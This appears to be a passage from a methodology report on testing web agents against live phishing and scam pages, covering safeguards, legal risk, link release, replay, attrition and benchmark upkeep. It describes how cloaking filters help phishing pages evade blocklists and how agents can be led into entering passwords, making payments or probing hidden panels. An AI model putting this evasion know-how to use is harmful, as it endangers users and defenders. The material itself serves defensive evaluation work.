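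In *PhishFarm*, Oest, Safaei and colleagues avoided dealing with criminals by putting 2,380 phishing pages of their own online. The pages were harmless and imitated PayPal with its permission. Each used one of six cloaking filters, based on real phishing kits, to decide which visitors would see the fake login. The team reported the pages to 10 anti-phishing organisations and measured whether and how quickly browsers blocked them. Simple cloaking made pages over 55% less likely to be blocked, on average.

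PhishFarm still raises the problem of fabricated reports, as does its successor, *PhishTime*, for which the team launched another 2,862 harmless sites. Oest and colleagues created fake phishing emails with invented victims and sent each report from a different address. PayPal had agreed to let the team use its brand, and Google had given them access to a private reporting system. But reports also went to organisations such as PhishTank and Netcraft, where they may have diverted attention from real attacks.

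The strongest defence is that the organisations learned something they could use. After a first round of tests in 2017, the PhishFarm team told Google, Microsoft, browser makers and the APWG what it had found, then ran the full test in 2018. The team reports that anti-phishing organisations can now better detect several kinds of cloaking. *PhishTime* also led PayPal to fix an apparent failure in its detection system. PhishFarm has since become an APWG programme, described in APWG's *Phish Farm Block List Latency Monitoring*. This suggests that APWG, which had received the team's findings, considered the method worthwhile.

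Both projects tested blocklists, but a similar design could work for web agents. A team could put a harmless Wrenpost login page on the open internet, with the courier's permission, and copy the cloaking from a real phishing kit. The agent would face a real web address and a working blocklist, while any password it entered would go to the researchers. The need for permission would limit the range of brands, though. For *PhishTime*, Oest and colleagues could arrange to work only with PayPal. They also had to study live criminal pages first to learn which tricks to copy, so this design reduces live exposure but doesn't remove it.

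### Safeguards can change the result

When a test requires a live page, a team can limit the harm with fairly standard precautions, but each can also affect what the agent sees or how far it gets.

| Safeguard | Harm it limits | Possible effect on the test |
|---|---|---|
| Invented identity and accounts | Criminals get a real person's data | Criminals may recognise details that testers reuse |
| No real payments | Criminals profit from the test | A scam that checks the card may stop before its later steps |
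| Disposable machine, erased after each visit | Malware stays on the testers' systems | The page may detect the unusual machine and hide the attack |
| Restricted outgoing traffic | The agent or malware reaches other systems | Parts of the page may fail to load |
| Human stop rule | The agent does something the team did not foresee | Some episodes end before the outcome is clear |

A made-up email address or phone number may belong to a real person, who could then receive the criminals' messages. The team should use an invented persona, like the one TraceScope's agent used, with email addresses and phone numbers the team controls.

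A stop rule works best if the team writes it before the test. The rule might require the supervisor to end the session when the agent tries to pay, opens a downloaded file or leaves the sites on the test list. If the log shows that the agent pressed the final payment button, the team can count a failure even if the software blocked the payment. If the supervisor stopped the agent before that point, the outcome is unknown and can't be counted as safe, because the agent might have gone on to pay.

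Supervision also limits the size of a test, because one person can't watch hundreds of sessions at once. Automatic blocks can stop predictable actions such as payments, so the supervisor can watch for unexpected ones.

### Legal limits

An ethics board's waiver doesn't remove legal risk. *The Menlo Report* warns that privacy and trespass laws may still require consent from the owner of a system or the people whose communications it holds. More than one country's laws may apply, since the criminals, the server and the impersonated company can be in different countries. A team therefore needs legal advice for its own case.

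Computer-misuse laws generally prohibit unauthorised access. Opening a public page is normally much less risky than guessing the address of a hidden file or trying passwords on a control panel. Criminals may have left such a panel open on a hacked site, but they can't give permission on the site owner's behalf. Given a vague task such as "find out what you can about this site", an agent might try these things without the tester intending it, so the task and the software should both rule them out.

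Good intentions may not be a defence. The BBC bought access to the botnet and changed the wallpaper on the hijacked computers to warn their owners. Critics said this had probably broken the UK's Computer Misuse Act 1990, because the BBC had accessed and altered the machines without permission. The BBC argued that the programme was in the public interest.

Terms of service can also restrict a test, and the AI provider, the cloud host and the supplier of the malicious addresses may each have their own. USENIX expects researchers who break such terms to have at least assessed the risks and concluded that breaking them was appropriate. A supplier's contract needs particular attention because, as Moore and Clayton found, it can prevent a team from warning anyone about the pages the team discovers.

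Data protection law may apply once a team stores information about identifiable people. Researchers who studied the Torpig botnet ended up with over 70 GB of stolen data, including more than a million Windows passwords. One of them later concluded that researchers should actively avoid collecting such data, because it creates a duty to notify victims.

A snapshot that fully records a phishing session may include a stranger's personal details. *The Menlo Report* recommends destroying risky data once the research has ended and others have had a reasonable period to check the results. A benchmark team that wants to keep its recordings for years should first remove personal data, then check that the pages still work.

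### Releasing malicious links

Other researchers need the addresses to check which pages a benchmark used, but a public list of working links can endanger people who download it. The list may also help criminals by revealing what defenders know, or by directing them to vulnerable sites and stolen passwords. Moore and Clayton argue that secrecy can also do harm, for example by slowing takedowns. In earlier work they found that sites reported publicly on PhishTank were less likely to be hacked again than those that appeared only on private lists.

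The simplest precaution is to mask the links, for example by replacing "http" with "hxxp" so that software doesn't make them clickable. This prevents accidental clicks but doesn't stop anyone from restoring the address.

A team can instead publish a cryptographic hash of each address, a code that is easy to compute from the address but hard to reverse. Anyone who already has an address can check whether it is on the list, and two teams can see how many pages their benchmarks share. But outsiders can't study the list as a whole, and a hosting company can't easily find out which of its customers' sites are on it.

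Waiting a month to publish a list makes it safer, because most of the phishing pages on it will be gone by then. The delay reduces reproducibility only slightly, since a later team couldn't repeat most of the live visits anyway. The team should still recheck the list before releasing it, looking for threats that are still live and domains that have new owners.

Another option is to share the links only with researchers who ask for them. The team can then check who is asking and set conditions, but someone has to answer requests for as long as the benchmark is in use. USENIX's 2027 rules normally require accepted papers to come with public data and code, but authors can withhold material because of "adversarial risk" if they explain why, which leaves room for restricted release.

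Hacked sites need separate treatment, because a delay doesn't remove the harm to their owners. Once the florist has deleted the Wrenpost page, the link is no longer dangerous, but the published list still associates the business with phishing. Moore and Clayton discussed one site's repeated hacking in a paper without asking permission, because the information was already public, and the site's owner complained. A benchmark team could avoid the problem by publishing the saved page with the florist's name and domain replaced, and giving the original address only to researchers who need to verify it.

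## How should tests on short-lived pages be run and reported?

Every agent should open the same page at the same time, and the team should check before and after the test that the page still shows the attack. The team should publish the score with the number of pages it lost and the reasons. Companies that test antivirus software and browsers have followed much of this procedure for years, but some of their rules need changing for web agents.

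### Rules for testing security products

The Anti-Malware Testing Standards Organization (AMTSO) brings together testing laboratories and the companies whose products they test. Its *Scam and Phishing Testing Guidelines* (AMTSO, 2026) are dated 29 May 2026 on the cover but 29 May 2025 on the last line. AMTSO tells testers to confirm that every online resource in an attack is working at the time of the test. A listing in a feed of known-bad sites isn't enough, because the site may be gone or now show something else. If a product gives no warning about a dead page, the tester should not count that as a failure.

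Dead pages make web agents look safer, so tests of these agents should not count a dead page as a pass. They should not count it as a failure either.

AMTSO also suggests letting developers challenge results before publication. If the tester agrees that an item was unsuitable, it should be removed from every product's results, as happened in the TraceScope test. Every product is then scored on the same items, but that doesn't make the comparison fair if only some developers file challenges. Suppose agents A and B each fail on 40 of 200 pages, and only A's developer complains. The tester removes 10 pages on which A failed, and B had failed on 4 of them. A's failure rate falls to 30 of 190 (16%) and B's to 36 of 190 (19%), so A ranks ahead of B even though it behaved no better. Testers can avoid this by reviewing every page by the same standard, whichever agent failed on it.

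Vendors' unequal access to disputes is a practical problem. AMTSO's *SE Labs Q3 2026 Endpoint Protection* (2026) includes a complaint from TotalAV, an antivirus vendor, that the laboratory SE Labs never contacted it about the test or let it dispute the findings. AMTSO still confirmed that the test met its standard. SE Labs had posted its test plan publicly, and only two vendors had taken participant status, which guarantees certain rights.

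Testers can avoid dead pages by making their own, but AMTSO warns that such pages have no reputation, a signal many products rely on. Testers can report the pages to reputation services before the test, but this may still not match how a real threat builds a reputation, and it can fill shared databases with irrelevant entries.

One of AMTSO's example tests uses a page of this kind to measure how quickly products block a new phishing site. The tester puts a realistic fake login page on a new domain and records when it goes public. Every hour, the tester tries to open the page with each product running, until all of them block it or a time limit, such as 72 hours, is reached. The tester logs when and how each product first blocked the page and what warning it showed. The login form must not store or transmit anything typed into it.

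Products that never block the page have no blocking time, so averaging over the rest would make slow products look faster than they are. It is better to report the share of products that have blocked the page by each hour or, if there are several pages, the share of pages blocked. A test with many pages would measure how quickly the blocklist in an agent's browser adds them, but not the agent's own judgement.

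### The same page on every machine

AV-Comparatives tests each phishing URL as soon as it arrives and decides afterwards whether it was valid. According to its *Anti-Phishing Test Methodology*, which is undated but mentions Windows 8, software sends the URL to all the test machines, which open it at the same time. The machines take screenshots, then restart and return to their original state before the next URL. The testers later exclude URLs that were offline, malfunctioning, duplicated or not phishing.

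Testing products before checking the pages avoids losing pages during the check. But the testers may then already know which products failed when they decide which pages to exclude, which could tempt them to choose based on the results. Giving that decision to someone who sees only the evidence about each page would remove the temptation.

AV-Comparatives also doesn't report how many URLs it discarded to get the 250 valid phishing URLs in its November 2025 test, or about 23 a day over 11 days.

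Cloaking can cause machines that open a page at the same moment to receive different content. AV-Comparatives' *Real-World Protection Test Methodology*, which covers malware, includes a check for differences between the files that ran on each machine. An agent test needs a similar comparison of the pages each agent received.

The malware test also has a useful rule for products that ask the user what to do. The tester always chooses "Allow", and if the machine then becomes infected, the tester records the result as "user-dependent", a separate category from protected and compromised.

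Web agents also often hand decisions back to the user. In *The Hard Part Comes After Search*, Gill, Ishmam and colleagues (2026) tested agents on KNOWS, a benchmark of 110 long tasks that combine web research with making documents, spreadsheets or slides. Two commercial agents, Comet and Atlas, sometimes stopped to ask for help, and the researchers told them to continue without it. That reply is reasonable in a test of ability, but in a scam test it could push an agent into making a payment it was right to question. The team should record the request for help as its own outcome and separately score anything the agent does after a scripted reply.

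### Recording an attack and replaying it

Some laboratories record the attack once and replay it to each product, so a takedown halfway through the test doesn't matter. *MRG Effitas 360° Consumer Assessment and Certification* (Lajsz, 2026) describes this design for a test in May 2026. The testing company MRG Effitas collects live phishing pages, confirms each one works on a clean machine, and then uses a replay proxy to serve the same page to every product.

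SE Labs' *Endpoint Protection Testing Methodology* (2019) justifies replay as a way to keep the test consistent when a threat behaves randomly and to make the attack easier for other laboratories to reproduce. Even with replay, a threat can stop working during the test, for instance because the criminals' control server has gone offline. SE Labs then excludes it for every product. SE Labs' *Web Security Gateway Testing Methodology* (2018) also allows the laboratory to host a threat on its own external server if the threat no longer behaves as it did when first seen.

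In both laboratories' tests, the products keep their internet access during a replay, so they can use information about the page that appeared after it was recorded. Suppose a team records the Wrenpost login at nine in the morning and replays it at five. A blocklist may have added the address in the meantime, causing a product that would have missed the page at nine to block it. An agent that looks up the address in a search engine could benefit in the same way. Lajsz's plan sets no maximum delay between recording and replay. The team should publish the delay for each item.

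Replay works well for security products because most of them decide when the page loads. It can also give every agent the same first page, but a live server or a replica has to supply any later page that nobody recorded.

### A protocol for web agents

These procedures can be adapted into a protocol for a live test, here with the Wrenpost page as the example.

1. The team publishes a plan before it collects any pages. A compliance report by AMTSO (2026) on another SE Labs test lists what such a plan should cover, including how the tester acquires, validates and classifies samples, how it scores them and how it handles disputes.
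2. The team takes addresses from several feeds within minutes of each report, records the time, and groups pages made with the same phishing kit.
3. A control browser, on a home connection in the targeted country, opens the page and looks for the content that the scoring rule depends on. For Wrenpost that is the password form, so a success code alone doesn't count.
4. All the agents start together, each with a clean browser profile, the same kind of internet connection and its own dummy account. The safeguards for live visits described earlier apply to every session.
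5. Software saves the screenshots, HTML and network traffic that each agent received, along with every action it took.
6. The control browser repeats its check when the last agent finishes, and the team then reports the page for takedown.
7. A reviewer who can't see the scores decides which items were valid, and the team applies each exclusion to all the agents.
8. The team publishes the results for each item with an attrition table.

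The two checks will sometimes disagree. If the password form was there at the start but gone at the end, the reviewer has to consult each agent's own record. Suppose agent A typed the password after two minutes, and the host deleted the page after four, while agent B was still reading the delivery message. The item can't be used to compare A with B, but A's failure was real, so the team should list it separately.

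A phishing site that uses cloaking may show its form to agent B and an error to agent A. A's user was protected on that visit, but only because the criminals' filter blocked A. A team measuring how often users encounter attacks should keep the item and record that A never saw the attack. A team comparing how well the agents recognise phishing should exclude the item for both. Neither team should record it as an attack that A resisted.

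Saved evidence matters most when someone disputes a result. In its *Scam & Phishing Evaluation H1 2026* (2026), Artifact Security plans a two-week window for disputes, with retests as needed. On the illustrative survival curve, only about 3% of phishing pages last two weeks, so retesting on the live page would usually be impossible. Artifact Security offers vendors its traffic captures and product logs, which can settle many disputes without a retest.

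The attrition table might look like this, with invented numbers.

| Stage | Phishing pages | Harmless pages |
|---|---|---|
| Collected | 400 | 200 |
| Duplicates | −60 | −4 |
| Domain name no longer resolved | −70 | −1 |
| Error or timeout, true state unknown | −40 | −5 |
| Loaded, but without the attack or the task | −30 | −6 |
| Changed or vanished during the runs | −20 | −2 |
| Not shown to every agent | −15 | −8 |
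| Scored for all agents | 165 | 174 |

Reporting why each page was lost helps readers judge how far the score could be wrong. Suppose an agent failed on 33 of the 165 scored pages, or 20%. If the team reported only the totals, the other 175 of the 340 distinct phishing pages could have gone either way, so the agent's failure rate on all 340 could be anywhere from 10% to 61%. But the 70 pages whose names no longer resolved were almost certainly gone and could not have harmed anyone. Excluding them leaves 270 pages that may still have been dangerous and narrows the range to 12% to 51%. Most of the remaining uncertainty comes from errors and possible cloaking.

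### Repeated runs and slow agents

Agents don't always do the same thing twice, so a careful team would like several runs on each page, but a short-lived page may vanish before they finish. On the illustrative curve, a page that is still up an hour after its report has about a 3% chance of vanishing in the next 10 minutes and 13% in the next hour. Five 10-minute runs in a row take 50 minutes, so they would lose about four times as many pages as one run.

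Running the attempts at the same time solves that problem, but six agents with five attempts each would send 30 browsers to the page at once. A phishing server that detects scanners could respond to the burst with errors, making the page appear to be down only because of the test.

Extra runs on the same page also add less information than new pages do. Suppose an agent fails 90% of the time on a fifth of pages and 15% of the time on the rest, for an average of 30%. If p̄ is that average, V the variance of the failure rate from page to page, n the number of pages and k the number of runs on each, the 95% margin of error is about

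1.96 × √((V + (p̄(1 − p̄) − V) / k) / n)

Here V is 0.09. One run on each of 100 pages gives a margin of 9.0 percentage points, and five runs on each reduce it to 6.6. Using the same 500 runs on 500 different pages would reduce it to 4.0.

Repeats still help show whether a particular failure was a fluke. A sensible compromise is to run each agent once on the live page and do the repeats on a snapshot, at least for the steps the snapshot can reproduce. The team should report the two sets of results separately.

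An agent that takes an hour is more likely than one that takes five minutes to find that the payment page has disappeared before it gets there. If the team counted vanished pages as safe, an agent that would have failed on 30% of pages, always at the end of an hour, would appear to fail on 26%.

A time limit for all agents keeps the test window short, but it can penalise cautious agents, which may be slow because they are checking the company's registration or reading the terms. The team should use trial runs on replicas, where pages don't disappear, to set the limit. It should count unfinished episodes as a separate outcome and publish how long each agent took.

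### Keeping a benchmark up to date

A live phishing list can be used only once, but the harmless tasks that accompany it need regular upkeep. *Mind2Web 2* (2025), a benchmark of 130 long web-search tasks, has a maintenance policy that others have copied. Its developers promise to review the tasks periodically and ask users to report problems. If changes to a website make a task impossible, or much harder or easier, they will update the task or replace it with one of similar complexity and scope.

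Gill and colleagues modelled their policy for KNOWS on this one and made it more specific. They listed 23 web addresses and 20 tasks whose scoring depends on data taken from websites, and they will check these by hand. Automatic checks will run alongside the manual ones and replace them only if they prove consistently accurate. Every change to a task or its scoring creates a new version with a public log, and the old versions stay available.

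This avoids the problem the WebVoyager audit found, where each team edited its own copy of the benchmark. Gill and colleagues are too optimistic in also expecting the archive to keep old results reproducible. They chose not to save the web pages, because a fixed collection would limit where agents could search, so anyone who reruns an old version will run it on the current web. The archive does contain each version's tasks and scoring scripts, which let a reader find out exactly what an old score measured.

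Both benchmarks reduce the need for repairs by using tasks that agents can complete with information from many sites. A phishing benchmark can't do this for its malicious items, because the particular page is the threat.

Replacing expired tasks takes a lot of expert time. Each KNOWS task took about 9 to 18 hours of expert work. If 12% of the 110 tasks expired in a year, as happened with the undated Mind2Web tasks, writing about 13 replacements would take 120 to 240 hours. Fewer tasks may expire, since KNOWS depends less on individual sites.

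Neither policy gives a schedule for the checks or a date after which nobody should use a version. An expiry date would help, because a maintainer may lose interest or funding without announcing it. Maintainers could choose the date by deciding how much decay would matter. If a team wants to detect differences of 5 points in task completion and expects to lose 12% of its tasks a year, the losses alone will reach 5 points in about five months. The version should expire by then unless someone has rechecked it.

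Replicas and snapshots can work for much longer, but they need a review date too. At each review, the team can compare the benchmark's mix of scams with recent reports from victims and the police. A version that no longer resembles current fraud may still be useful for comparing agents, as long as the team labels it as outdated.

### Linking an old version to a new one

When a team replaces part of a benchmark, it can keep some items unchanged and use them to connect the old scores with the new. School exam boards similarly reuse a few questions from year to year. The shared items have to be stable, so for scam tests they would be snapshots or replicas.

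Suppose the old and new versions each have 200 items and share 100 of them. Agent A took the old version in January, and agent B took the new one in July.

| Items | Agent A, January | Agent B, July |
|---|---|---|
| 100 shared items | 24 failures | 12 failures |
| 100 old items, since removed | 36 failures | not tested |
| 100 new items | not tested | 50 failures |
| Total score | 30% | 31% |

B failed half as often as A on the shared items, even though their total scores make them look equally safe, so the new items must be harder. If A alone failed on 16 of the shared items and B alone on 4, the difference of 12 points has a margin of error of about 8, and B is probably the safer agent.

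The team can also estimate how A would have scored on the new version. B's odds of failure were about 7.3 times as high on the new items (50/50) as on the shared ones (12/88). If the odds rise by the same factor for every agent, A's odds go from 24/76 to about 2.3, or a failure rate of 70% on the new items. A's failure rate on the whole new version would then be about 47%, compared with B's 31%. This estimate is rough, because random error alone puts A's failure rate on the new items between about 50% and 84%.

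The calculation assumes that the shared items measure the same thing for both agents, which may not be true if there is contamination. Suppose B's model had seen the shared items in training and would otherwise have failed on 24 of them, the same as A. The odds of failure would then rise only 3.2-fold on the new items, and A's predicted failure rate on them would be 50%, equal to B's, so B's whole lead would have been due to contamination.

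The link can also fail when the new items test a different weakness. If the shared items are all password pages and the new ones mostly involve small fees, an agent trained to protect passwords may do well on the shared items and badly on the new ones. No single factor would fit both that agent and one without the training. If nearly every agent passes the shared items, there are too few failures to estimate a factor. A browser update can also change how a snapshot behaves.

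Shared pages can't be used to link blocklist scores across rounds, because a list can score better on those pages in a later round just because it has had more time to add them. The four AV-Comparatives rounds in 2025 appear to have had no URLs in common, but shared URLs would not have explained Chrome's falling score.

If agent A is still available, the team can avoid most of these assumptions by running it on the new version. Companies often retire or update their models, so it is safer to run agent A when the new version comes out. Running two or three older agents on both versions would also show whether the difficulty changed by a similar amount for all of them.

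### Matching the design to the question

No single design can measure current exposure and also stay the same for years, so a team needs to choose its question first.

| Question | Suitable design | What to publish with the score |
|---|---|---|
| How often do current threats get past this agent and its browser? | Live test | Date, feeds, blocklist settings and attrition table |
| Does the agent recognise a malicious page when it sees one? | Snapshot | Capture date, what the copy lacks and results on harmless pages |
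| What does the agent do over several steps? | Replica | Which parts the team invented or changed |
| Is this year's agent safer than last year's? | The same replicas, or snapshots for recognition alone | Benchmark version, agent settings and possible training exposure |
| How quickly does the browser block a new threat? | Harmless phishing page made by the team | Time online and the share blocked at each hour |

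Some laboratories already combine live and simulated tests. MRG Effitas' *360° Assessment & Certification Programme Q2 2026* (2026) pairs a test on phishing pages from the wild with a simulator that uses five crafted phishing URLs. The simulator also uses an exact clone of a login page, so a product must detect the fake from its content alone. One of the eight products, Symantec Endpoint Protection, earned the phishing certification. Five URLs can expose a weakness but are too few to rank products. A product that blocked three of them could have a true block rate anywhere from 15% to 95%.

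A combined test for web agents could start with a small round on live pages. The team would use recordings from that round as snapshots for repeated runs, and could build replicas of some of the sites for use in later years. If an agent's failure rate then rose on live pages but stayed the same on the replicas, new kinds of scam or a weaker blocklist would be more likely causes than a general loss of caution. If it rose on both, the agent itself would be the most likely cause.

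For six agents, such a test might include:

- 100 live phishing pages and 100 harmless pages, with one run each (1,200 runs)
- 50 snapshots, with four runs each (1,200 runs)
- 50 replicas, with four runs each (1,200 runs)

At the loss rate in the invented attrition table, the team would need to collect about 240 phishing addresses to end up with 100. Gill and colleagues paid about $0.73 per task for DeepSeek V4 Pro and $10 for Claude Opus 4.7. At those prices, the 3,600 runs would cost between $2,600 and $36,000. Most scam tests are shorter than KNOWS tasks, so the cost would probably be towards the lower end.

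Labour would cost more. If each replica took as long as a KNOWS task, 50 of them would take 450 to 900 hours. Supervising the live round would take about 50 hours if each page took 15 minutes and one person could watch all six agents, or about 100 hours if it took two people. A team with less money could use published replicas such as ScamWorld's and spend its time on the live round, which must be repeated whenever anyone wants a current figure.
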